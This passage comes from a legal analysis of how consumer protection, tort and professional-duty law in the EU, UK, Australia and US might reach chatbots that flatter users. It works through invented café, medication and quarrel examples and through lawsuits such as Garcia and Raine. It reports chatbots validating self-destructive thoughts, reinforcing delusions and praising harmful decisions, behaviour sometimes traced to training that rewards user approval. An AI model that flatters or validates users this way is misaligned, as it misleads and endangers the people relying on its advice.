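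Article 17 mainly requires companies to let users switch such features off. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves. The Commission considered having the features off by default for everyone but rejected this partly because of its effect on business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted users to opt in. An off switch would work especially badly for flattery because people often don't notice they are being flattered, whereas they know when a video starts by itself.

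Article 10 may be more useful. It would forbid companies to design or operate online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog observes that this would bind every trader with an online interface, whereas a similar rule in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms. The authority would have to persuade a court that the wording of a chatbot's replies is part of how the company operates its interface. That seems arguable, since the conversation is most of what a chatbot user sees.

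The proposal would also ban ten specific designs in all circumstances. According to Punto Informatico, the leaked list included hidden prices, fake notifications and repeated pressure to reverse a choice. None of them resembles flattering advice. The Commission could add designs later without a new act of Parliament and Council, but it would have to describe the forbidden conduct precisely enough for companies to avoid it. That would be difficult because experts disagree over what counts as sycophancy.

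The new wording would extend vulnerability beyond a person's age, health or credulity to include misfortunes or circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is less satisfied, because loneliness, exhaustion and money worries can change how people respond to commercial pressure. A recently bereaved user would have a good chance of meeting the test, but someone who was only lonely might not.

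Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, reports that an accompanying reform could let the Commission itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU. In cases that national authorities coordinate across borders, each country's maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the member states concerned. For a company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover, €1 billion of it in those states, the maximum would be €600 million under the reform and at least €40 million in a coordinated national case.

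Industry opposed a new act from the start. Goutbeek (2025) reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued in the public consultation that existing EU law already addresses these harms. An authority that brought a case about manipulative design under the current directive could cite those submissions against them.

Children would get stronger protection from the other proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 would require providers to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would cover general conversational chatbots as well as companions if minors can use them. Roeingh notes that consistently agreeable replies can make a chatbot feel like a friend and that this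 behaviour may come from training, which Article 14 does not expressly address. A provider could remove a chatbot's declarations of affection and leave the flattery in place. The rule would also not directly protect the four example users, who are all adults.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the directive's tests after leaving the EU. The unfair-practices rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 took effect in April 2025, and the law firm Lewis Silkin describes them as equivalent to those they replaced. An authority must still show a misleading, aggressive or careless practice and a likely effect on a transactional decision, so the quarrel raises the same problem as in the EU.

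The British definition of vulnerability is broader than the directive's. It includes people's circumstances, which need not be grave. This would make it easier to argue that a user in the middle of a family quarrel, or one frightened by a drug's side effects, deserves extra protection.

The largest change is in enforcement. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used to need a court order to stop an unfair practice. It can now decide for itself that a company has broken the law and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the company can appeal to a court. The CMA opened its first cases under these powers in November 2025. They concerned online pricing, and it is much easier to prove that a company left out a fee than that its chatbot's advice wasn't candid.

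### Australia

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids conduct in trade or commerce that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to mislead or deceive. It has no separate test of a transactional decision. The section protects businesses as well as consumers, so the café user's commercial purpose would not matter. A person who suffers loss because of the conduct can sue for compensation, and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can seek an injunction.

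The ACCC's case against the hotel-comparison site Trivago is a close parallel to flattery by chatbots. Trivago advertised that it would help people find the cheapest rates. In 2020 the Federal Court found that its ranking algorithm gave considerable weight to how much each booking site paid per click, and that in about two-thirds of listings the most prominent offer was not the cheapest. In 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. A company that advertised honest feedback while rewarding its chatbot for users' approval would be in much the same position. The ACCC would find this harder to prove, however, because the honesty of feedback is harder to check than the price of a room.

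Australian law may also apply to the chatbot's own statements. In 2013 the High Court held that Google had not itself made the misleading claims in advertisers' sponsored links, because users would understand that Google was only passing them on. No advertiser wrote the café reply, so the company would find it harder to argue that it was only passing on someone else's words. It could still argue that users don't take a chatbot's remarks as statements by the company.

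If a court did attribute the reply to the company, section 4 would help the user. It treats a statement about the future as misleading if the person making it has no reasonable grounds, and it requires the defendant to produce some evidence of those grounds. If the chatbot had told the user that the café would be full from its opening week, the company would have to show some basis for that forecast, and the user's own optimism would hardly be enough.

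Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law carries no fines, but the law's more specific bans on false claims about goods and services do. In November 2022, Australia raised the maximum fine for companies that breach those bans to the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained, or, if a court cannot determine the benefit, 30% of turnover during the breach.

The ban on misleading conduct does not cover a company that openly sells a flattering chatbot. In November 2024, an Australian government consultation paper proposed a general ban on unfair trading to address this kind of gap. The ban would cover conduct that unreasonably distorts or manipulates consumers' economic decisions and causes them material detriment, "financial or otherwise". If enacted in those terms, it would combine the European focus on consumers' decisions with the American focus on harm, though the harm would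 not have to be financial.

### The DeepSeek case

Italy has already used consumer law against an unreliable chatbot. In June 2025 its competition authority, the AGCM, opened an investigation into DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the chatbot of the same name. The AGCM suspected that DeepSeek had not warned users clearly and immediately enough that the chatbot could hallucinate. In January 2026 the AGCM announced that it had closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, including warnings in Italian. It made no finding that DeepSeek had broken the law.

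The case suggests that a European authority will treat a chatbot's general unreliability as information that consumers need, even if it has not identified anyone harmed by a false answer. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot's tendency to favour the user's own plans. But a settlement about disclosure does not require the company to improve the chatbot's answers, and a warning about hallucinations would not alert the café user to flattery.

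### Injury and intent

The main difference from American unfairness law is in what an enforcer must prove about harm.

| Law | Harm the enforcer must prove | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| US unfairness test | Substantial injury, or a likelihood of it | Not required |
| EU directive and UK act | None, but usually a likely effect on a transactional decision | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | An effect on behaviour is enough, but "purposefully" leaves room for argument |
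| Australian ban on misleading conduct | None, unless the claimant wants compensation | Not required |

American deception law is closer to the European approach, since it requires a likely effect on consumers' choices rather than loss. If a company has made no promise of candour, however, the FTC would have to prove injury, while a European authority could argue that the company had failed to exercise professional diligence and that its flattery kept people using the product.

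In *UPC Magyarország*, the Court of Justice treated the cable company's honest mistake as irrelevant. A chatbot company therefore could not defend itself under the directive by showing that flattery had entered through its training data by accident, although an authority might reduce the fine. If internal records confirmed The Decoder's account of the April 2025 launch, they would still help to show in an American unfairness case why OpenAI took the risk. A European authority could also use the return visits that swayed management as direct evidence that the update affected transactional decisions.

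## Negligence and defective design

A person who sues in tort over flattering advice must prove that the flattery changed what happened to them, which is often harder than proving that a chatbot flatters its users. They don't have to show that the company promised candour or harmed anyone else.

### Duty, breach, causation and damage

A negligence claim needs a duty of care, a breach of it, causation, and damage of a kind that the law compensates.

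In Florida, people owe a duty of care if their activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others that they can control. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), the judge applied this rule to the company behind Character.AI. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became deeply attached to the app's chatbots and died by suicide. The company argued that it had no special relationship with him. The judge found no authority for treating its control of the app like a hospital's custody of a patient, but she held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. She also noted Garcia's many allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers.

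A developer that has measured its chatbot's flattery could hardly call the risk unforeseeable. OpenAI may still argue that it could not predict what a particular user would do. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman in a Florida university shooting planned and had no duty to warn. This argument would be weaker in the medication example, where the user states the plan in the chat and is also the person in danger.

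A company that knows about a risk is in breach only if it failed to take a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. Under it, leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose 100,000 users a year tell a chatbot they have decided to stop taking a prescribed drug. If flattery leads to a serious injury for one in 10,000 of them, at an average cost of $500,000, the expected loss is $5 million a year. Training the chatbot to suggest calling the doctor would be a reasonable precaution if it cost $1 million, including any lost business. Juries rarely do this calculation, but a company's test results and budgets could show that it knew of a cheap remedy and did not use it.

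### Whether a chatbot's answer is more like a book or a chart

The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* explains that product liability rules matter most when ordinary tort law would prevent an injured person from recovering damages. A plaintiff who wants to rely on these rules must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product.

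The main obstacle is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Ninth Circuit, 1991). Two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose what to eat, became critically ill, and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, which had neither written nor edited it. The court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, though the printed volume might be. It refused to make an exception for instructions about dangerous activities, because it saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise properly and one on how to live a good life.

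Courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products, including in a California case where the chart omitted the highest ground near a landing site. The Ninth Circuit accepted those cases because charts, like compasses, are technical tools. It considered the mushroom guide more like a book about how to use a compass. The court suggested that software that fails to do what its maker designed it to do might also count as a product.

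LexPlug's *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co* summarises a 1983 decision in which the court treated charts as products, partly because they were mass-produced. The court contrasted them with architectural plans and other information that a business tailors to an individual customer.

| Item | How the customer gets it | Legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom guide | Every buyer gets the same text | The ideas are not a product |
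| Aeronautical chart | Every pilot gets the same technical data | A product |
| Architect's plans | The architect draws them for one client | Probably a service |
| Chatbot's reply about the café | A mass-produced model writes it for one user | Unsettled |

The café reply expresses an opinion, as a book does, and goes to only one recipient, as an architect's plans do. It also leaves out the rent, much as the faulty chart left out the high ground. But the chart failed to meet its maker's own standards, while there is no agreed standard for what a review of a business plan must mention.

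A plaintiff would do better to argue that the model is the product and its tendency to agree is the defect. Every customer gets the same model, even though its replies differ. The tendency would be a defect even when a user happened to be right, because the model would have agreed either way.

*Winter* gives a chatbot company less protection against a negligence claim. The court held that publishers need not check the accuracy of the books they publish. But a chatbot company trained the system that wrote the reply, so it can't blame an independent author. The court also accepted that a publisher can take on a duty to check. It distinguished an earlier case against *Good Housekeeping*, which had examined a product and given it a seal of approval. A company that advertised its chatbot as a reviewer of business plans would be closer to *Good Housekeeping* than to the publisher of the mushroom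 guide.

### The Garcia ruling and settlement

The judge in *Garcia* relied on a similar distinction. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not to the extent that they concerned ideas or expression within it. The alleged defects included missing age checks, no way to report problems, and chatbots that imitated human mannerisms such as stuttering. The judge reasoned that these defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

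Flattery is harder to classify because rewarding a model for agreement is a design choice, but users encounter the result only in what the chatbot writes. A plaintiff could point out that the human mannerisms in *Garcia* also took the form of words. The company could reply that the medication user was harmed by an idea, namely that stopping the drug was wise.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims. The judge allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the other claims proceed.

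Garcia, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. The companies also agreed in principle to settle several other suits, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). In October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and began looking for a buyer, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

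The ruling binds no other court, and at that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that such early victories may give plaintiffs false hope.

### Raine and the San Francisco cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 (*Raine v. OpenAI*). Their claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Their central allegation is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to encourage and validate whatever their son said, including his most self-destructive thoughts. They say this, along with the chatbot's memory and human-like manner, made him dependent on it. The complaint covers months of conversations, so it does not depend on the April 2025 update.

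OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its November 2025 response to his parents' lawsuit, the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide before he began using it. His parents can argue that validation in other replies undermined those messages, but they will need the full transcript to show how he responded to each.

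In February 2026 a judge in the same court granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

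The order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists a suit by Allan Brooks, whose supposed mathematical discovery appears in Florida's complaint. Brooks survived, so his case may show whether users can recover for psychological harm alone. Courts often reject such negligence claims unless the plaintiff was also physically injured or endangered. Tech Observer describes a similar May 2026 suit by Paul Hebert, who alleges months of psychological harm.

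The number of cases is growing quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five new private complaints from one week in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three that month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. No verdict appears to have settled the question in *Raine* or the coordinated cases.

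Some suits involve harm to someone other than the user. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal court refused to halt a suit alleging that ChatGPT validated a man's belief that his mother was spying on him. He later killed her and himself. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes allegations that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to kill him. These cases are far more extreme than the quarrel example, but they also begin with a chatbot endorsing one person's account of a relative.

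### What a less flattering version would prove

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law by legal scholars, sets out an influential test for defective design. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

Some states make it easier for plaintiffs by not requiring proof of an alternative design. In California, a plaintiff can win by proving that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiff can instead prove that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court also declined in 2015 to require proof of an alternative design. But a working alternative would help a plaintiff in any state, because it would counter the defence that flattery is unavoidable.

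The alternative design could be another version of the model, a comparable competitor, or the same model with different instructions. A plaintiff should choose the longer instruction that Pulipaka and colleagues tested over the accuracy-first one, which the company could say endangers distressed users by making replies colder.

An expert could link the alternative to an injury by running the user's message through both versions 100 times. If the version on sale praised the decision to stop the medication in 80 replies and the alternative praised it in five, the reply the user received was probably not a fluke. This test works well for the first reply but less well for later ones, because a user who received a different answer would probably have written something different next. The expert would then have to simulate the user, and the company could challenge the simulation. This limitation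 matters because most of the failures that Pulipaka and colleagues found came after the first reply.

Even a successful comparison would show only that the company could have sold a more candid chatbot. The plaintiff must still prove that more candid advice would have prevented the injury.

If the company itself released the safer version after the injury, the rules of evidence may limit how a plaintiff can use that version in court. Federal courts generally don't admit a later improvement as proof of negligence or a defect, but they may admit it to show that the improvement was feasible if the company disputes that. California's equivalent rule does not apply to strict product liability. The withdrawal of OpenAI's April 2025 update might therefore be more useful to a plaintiff injured before it in San Francisco's state court than in a federal one.

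### The medication example

A user who falls ill after stopping a prescribed drug has suffered an injury that tort law plainly covers. The company would mainly dispute causation, since the user had already decided to stop before the chatbot replied. The user must prove that a candid reply would probably have changed that decision and that stopping the drug caused the illness.

Suppose 100 people tell a chatbot that they have decided to stop. If 60 would do so after a candid reply and 75 after a flattering one, flattery accounts for 15 of the 75 who stop. Without further evidence, the chance that it caused any one of the 75 to stop is 20%. A plaintiff usually has to show that causation is more likely than not, meaning a chance above 50%. Statistics alone would be enough only if flattery more than doubled the number of people who stopped.

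Evidence about the individual user can change those odds. The user's case is stronger if they asked the chatbot whether to call the doctor first, or if they had followed a pharmacist's advice in a similar situation. Messages showing that the user had already thrown the pills away would help the company.

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. If she followed the schedule, it could be easier to connect to her death than a few words of praise would be. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes another plaintiff, who says that inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His lawyers would need to show whether the chatbot was agreeing with his wish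 to wait or was simply wrong.

The user could also claim that the company failed to warn of the flattery. According to the judge in *Garcia*, this claim fails if the plaintiff already knew the risk, but a plaintiff does not have to plead a history of obeying warnings. The company could argue that a warning would have made no difference, citing the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, in which warnings barely changed people's views. The user could cite the same experiment to argue that the company should have changed the chatbot instead of relying on a warning.

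### The café example

The café user has lost $40,000 but suffered no physical injury, so most tort claims would fail. Courts usually recognise no general duty to avoid carelessly causing purely financial loss, partly because a single mistake can cost many people money and partly because customers can bargain over financial risks in a contract. Strict product liability has a similar limit, since it covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product, but not purely financial loss.

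The main exception is negligent misrepresentation, defined in section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. A business is liable if it carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions and they lose money by justifiably relying on it. It is liable only to people it intends to guide or knows the recipient will pass the information to, and only for losses in the kind of transaction it means to influence. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), for example, public weighers certified the weight of some beans for a particular buyer. The certificate overstated the weight, so the buyer overpaid, and the weighers had to make up the difference.

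The café user fits this part of the rule better than a newspaper reader does. The Ninth Circuit cites cases in which courts refused to compensate investors who relied on inaccurate financial publications, including a suit against *The Wall Street Journal*. Those publications were written for any reader, whereas the chatbot advised one person about one investment. The company might be liable even if the user paid nothing, because it supplies the advice in the course of its business.

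The remaining conditions are harder to meet. Courts often exclude opinions and predictions, and "carefully thought through" is partly an opinion. The user could argue that the phrase also implies a factual claim, that the chatbot had checked the plan and found no major gap. The company would answer that the user wrote the plan, knew how long a café must pay rent, and had no good reason to rely on a chatbot's approval.

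Chatbot users usually enter a contract by accepting terms of service, and the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* excludes liability for negligent misrepresentations that one party makes while performing a contract with the other. OpenAI's terms have also limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months. If a court enforced that limit, a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240.

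The parties would also dispute causation. With candid advice, the user might have abandoned the café, or might only have looked for a cheaper lease and lost the money anyway. If the café failed because roadworks closed the street for a year, the missing rent might have had little to do with it.

### What tort and UDAP law can each do

Tort law is better suited than consumer protection law to cases of a single serious injury. A court can award money for medical bills, pain and lost earnings, and sometimes punitive damages for reckless conduct. People who never used the chatbot may also be able to sue if it foreseeably contributed to their injuries.

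A private suit can also produce evidence and protection quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a judge kept his account blocked and gave OpenAI until 17 April, about a week after she sued, to hand over his chat logs. California, by contrast, complained that its subpoenas to OpenAI had produced little.

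UDAP law is better suited to losses that are financial, small or spread across many users. The economic loss doctrine generally does not prevent an attorney general from seeking repayment for consumers. The state can also ask for civil penalties and an order covering every user, and it can act before anyone is hurt. Injured users can add a UDAP claim to a tort suit, as Garcia did, but they usually have to show how the practice affected them. The judge accepted Garcia's claim because she had alleged that her son believed the characters were real, though she had not alleged that he believed the chatbots posing as therapists were licensed.

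In the invented medication example, none of the 75 people who stopped their medication after a flattering reply could prove causation from the statistics alone, so all of them might lose their tort suits. But an attorney general could use the same statistics to show that flattery led about 15 more people in every 100 to stop, without having to identify those people.

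## Standards that bind professional advisers

A lawyer who tells a client only what the client wants to hear breaks a professional rule, even if the flattery does no harm and the lawyer never advertised candour. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 2.1, which nearly every state has adopted, requires lawyers to "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". According to Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025), the rule has stayed essentially the same since 1983. Financial advisers and doctors also have duties that rule out most flattery. But these duties bind people in particular roles, and a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot can usually say it has taken on none of them.

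### What professionals owe their clients

The official comment on Rule 2.1, in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-502.1. Advisor*, entitles clients to their lawyer's honest assessment, including facts they would rather not confront. The lawyer may try to keep up the client's morale and put the advice "in as acceptable a form as honesty permits". Lawyers therefore distinguished tact from flattery decades before anyone tried to do so for chatbots. The rule also lets lawyers discuss moral, economic and social considerations, so a lawyer hired to review the café user's lease could point out that the budget includes no rent after the first year.

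Bryan Rotella, an attorney, contrasts lawyers' advice with a chatbot's in the Washington Examiner's *Your AI sycophant will see you now*. A gaming executive asked his lawyers whether he could avoid a payment of more than $250 million, and they warned him that doing so would lead to lawsuits. A chatbot gave him a step-by-step plan, which he followed, and a Delaware court ruled that he had breached the contract. The story doesn't quite prove that the chatbot flattered him, since it may have been following an instruction to produce a plan. Under Rule 2.1, though, the lawyers had to warn him whether or not he wanted to hear it.

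The Securities and Exchange Commission treats investment advisers as fiduciaries. Under its 2019 interpretation of the law, their duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. Their duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first, and they must disclose any conflict of interest fully enough for the client to give informed consent. An adviser who tried to keep a client's business by praising every investment the client proposed would probably breach both duties.

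Brokers, who carry out trades for customers, have a narrower obligation. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020, a broker who recommends a trade to an ordinary investor must have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in the customer's best interest. Carrying out a trade that the customer chose, even a bad one, is not a recommendation, but calling the trade excellent may be one if a reasonable customer would take the praise as a suggestion to go ahead.

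Doctors must show the skill and care of a reasonable practitioner in their field. That includes telling patients about the risks of refusing care. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), a woman died of cervical cancer after never having a Pap smear, which tests for the disease. California's Supreme Court held that a doctor must explain the material risks when a patient declines a recommended test. A doctor would be in a similar position if a patient decided to stop taking a prescribed drug. The patient has the right to stop, but the doctor should explain what could happen.

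A client can sue for malpractice if a professional falls below the standard of care. Unlike most tort claims, such a suit can recover purely financial losses, but the client must prove that the professional's failure caused them, as in other negligence suits. Professional discipline doesn't require proof of a loss, so a state bar could reprimand a lawyer for flattering a client even if the client lost nothing.

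### What triggers each duty

| Adviser | What triggers the duty | Whether a general chatbot meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Representing a client, with or without a fee | No, although legal advice on a user's own case may count as practising without a licence |
| Investment adviser | Being in the business of advising others about securities, for compensation | Possibly, when a paying user asks about particular investments |
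| Broker | Recommending a securities trade or strategy to an ordinary investor | No, unless a brokerage runs the chatbot |
| Doctor or therapist | Taking someone on as a patient | Probably not, unless a clinic runs the chatbot |

A single free conversation can create a professional duty if the person asking reasonably relies on the answer, so not charging for advice protects a chatbot company less than it might hope. In *Togstad v. Vesely* (1980), a woman asked a lawyer whether she could sue over the treatment that had left her husband paralysed. He told her in a single meeting that he didn't think she had a case, and charged her nothing. She did not pursue the matter until it was too late to sue. Minnesota's Supreme Court held that she had been his client, and upheld a verdict of about $650,000.

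But the defendant in *Togstad* was a lawyer, which is the condition for malpractice liability that a chatbot company doesn't meet. Courts could extend malpractice to companies that act like professionals, but so far unqualified advisers have more often been punished for practising without a licence. That charge doesn't depend on whether the advice was flattering, or even wrong.

Rotella describes a lawsuit that takes this approach. A woman had settled a disability claim and then asked a chatbot whether her lawyer had been gaslighting her. The chatbot answered yes, then drafted motions and cited nonexistent cases. Her 74 filings cost roughly $300,000. In March 2026 an insurance company sued, alleging that the chatbot had functioned as an unlicensed attorney. If the account is right, the trouble began with a flattering answer to a one-sided story, much like the quarrel example. The insurer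 would need to prove that the chatbot practised law, but not that flattery started the trouble.

### The line between publishing and personal advice

People can publish financial opinions without owing their readers a fiduciary duty, and a chatbot company might claim the same freedom. The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered investment advisory firm until the SEC revoked its registration after his convictions for offences including misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing newsletters, one of which had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him.

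The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser broadly enough to include someone who sells written reports about securities, but it excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". In Lowe v. SEC (1985), the Supreme Court held that Christopher Lowe's newsletters fell within this exclusion, despite his criminal record. The Court reasoned that Congress had meant to regulate people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns", and Lowe sent every subscriber the same newsletter.

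Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline. The trial court barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and in the Supreme Court he did not contest the ban on a hotline for personalised advice. A chatbot that discusses one user's savings and goals looks much more like the hotline than the newsletter. The Court explained that the dangers of fraud, deception and overreaching arise in personal communications but not in publications sold on an open market. That reasoning applies well to flattery, because a newsletter with 19,000 readers cannot praise each reader's portfolio.

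A chatbot company could argue that the Investment Advisers Act doesn't cover it. In Lowe v. SEC, the Supreme Court described the relationships covered by the Act as fiduciary and person-to-person, and a chatbot is not a person. The Court also noted that the SEC had not shown that Lowe controlled his subscribers' money, and a general chatbot doesn't usually control its users' money either. Neither point seems decisive. Robo-advisers, which give automated investment advice, already register with the SEC like other advisers, so using software doesn't take a business outside the Act.

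The definition covers only people who advise "for compensation", which is a more serious obstacle. SEC staff have long read the phrase to include almost any economic benefit, such as a single fee for a bundle of services. A monthly subscription might therefore count as compensation, but the company probably has a better defence if the account is free.

Courts have made a similar distinction for legal advice. In a 1967 case about Norman Dacey's book *How to Avoid Probate!*, New York's highest court ruled that selling legal forms and instructions to the public was not practising law, because Dacey had no personal relationship with his readers. A chatbot goes further than Dacey did when it applies the law to the facts a user has typed in.

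### Laws on AI therapists and AI doctors

Several legislatures have acted before courts have decided what role a chatbot plays. Illinois's 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

The act's definitions are broad. Therapy means services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health, and therapeutic communication includes reassurance or empathy in response to distress, if it takes place in a clinical or professional setting. A company like OpenAI would rely on the act's exemption for self-help materials that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy". An enforcer could object that a chatbot's tailored replies are hardly "materials", but the company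 would have the stronger argument as long as it didn't market the chatbot as a therapist.

Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bans only systems "specifically programmed" to deliver care that would need a licence if a person provided it. But it also forbids a company to state or imply that its system can provide professional mental health care, or to knowingly program the system to say so, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation. The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape of AI therapy apps* (2025) reported that many such laws don't cover general chatbots, which companies don't explicitly market for therapy.

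In 2026 Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont passed their own restrictions on AI therapy chatbots, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), though Rhode Island's doesn't take effect until January 2027. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists these five along with Illinois and Nevada. Tennessee's law covers AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, so a chatbot that flattered distressed users without claiming a qualification would probably not break it.

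Maine and Vermont tie their rules to consumer protection law. The law firm Orrick notes that a violation of Maine's act may also violate the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026), a company that offers mental health services without a professional violates the state's Consumer Protection Act. Injured users and the attorney general can both sue without separately proving that the service was deceptive or unfair.

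The final text of Vermont's bill covers only services delivered through therapeutic communications and "therapeutic decisions", which it defines as final clinical determinations about diagnosis or about starting, changing or ending treatment. It may therefore not reach general chatbots, even though legislators dropped an exemption for self-help resources that had been in earlier versions. Suppose the drug in the medication example is an antidepressant. The user has already decided to stop taking it and the chatbot only applauds, so a court might well conclude that the chatbot made no such determination. Whether a state can restrict such talk is also a free-speech question, which *Chiles v. Salazar* raised about human therapists.

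California has concentrated on professional titles. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) bans AI systems' advertising and functions from using any term that implies a licensed human health professional is providing the advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the licensing boards can seek injunctions. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over characters that claimed to hold medical licences. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that a journalist then got chatbots on five other sites to supply false Pennsylvania licence numbers.

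People will presumably take a chatbot's praise more seriously if they believe it is a doctor. The chatbot in the medication example never claims to be one, though, so it would comply with California's law while encouraging the user to stop a prescribed drug. A chatbot called "Dr Smith" might violate the law even if its advice were excellent.

Utah's March 2025 law, HB 452, allows mental health chatbots, rather than banning them, if they disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them (Quartz, 2026). These conditions do not address flattery.

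### Bills that would make operators pay

New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) would attach liability to a chatbot's advice itself, although its title refers to chatbots "impersonating" licensed professionals. Its main provision, as quoted by the law firm Dechert, would bar a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws reserve for professionals. Users could sue whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot for actual damages. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, a disclaimer would be no defence, and developers who only license their technology to others would be exempt. The bill reached its third reading in March 2026 but was in the Senate Rules Committee that summer.

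Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill would leave courts to guess where lawful information ends and professional practice begins. The bill would also make candid legal advice just as unlawful as flattering legal advice, although candid advice would less often cause damages. A company's safest response would be to refuse such questions and refer the user to a professional. That would be better for the user in the medication example, who mostly needs a referral to the doctor, but worse for someone who can't afford a lawyer and wants to know what an eviction notice means.

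New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 does not depend on professional roles. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that it would classify chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. That would settle whether a chatbot is a product, which courts now disagree on. The bill was in committee in November.

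### Supervised prescribing in Utah

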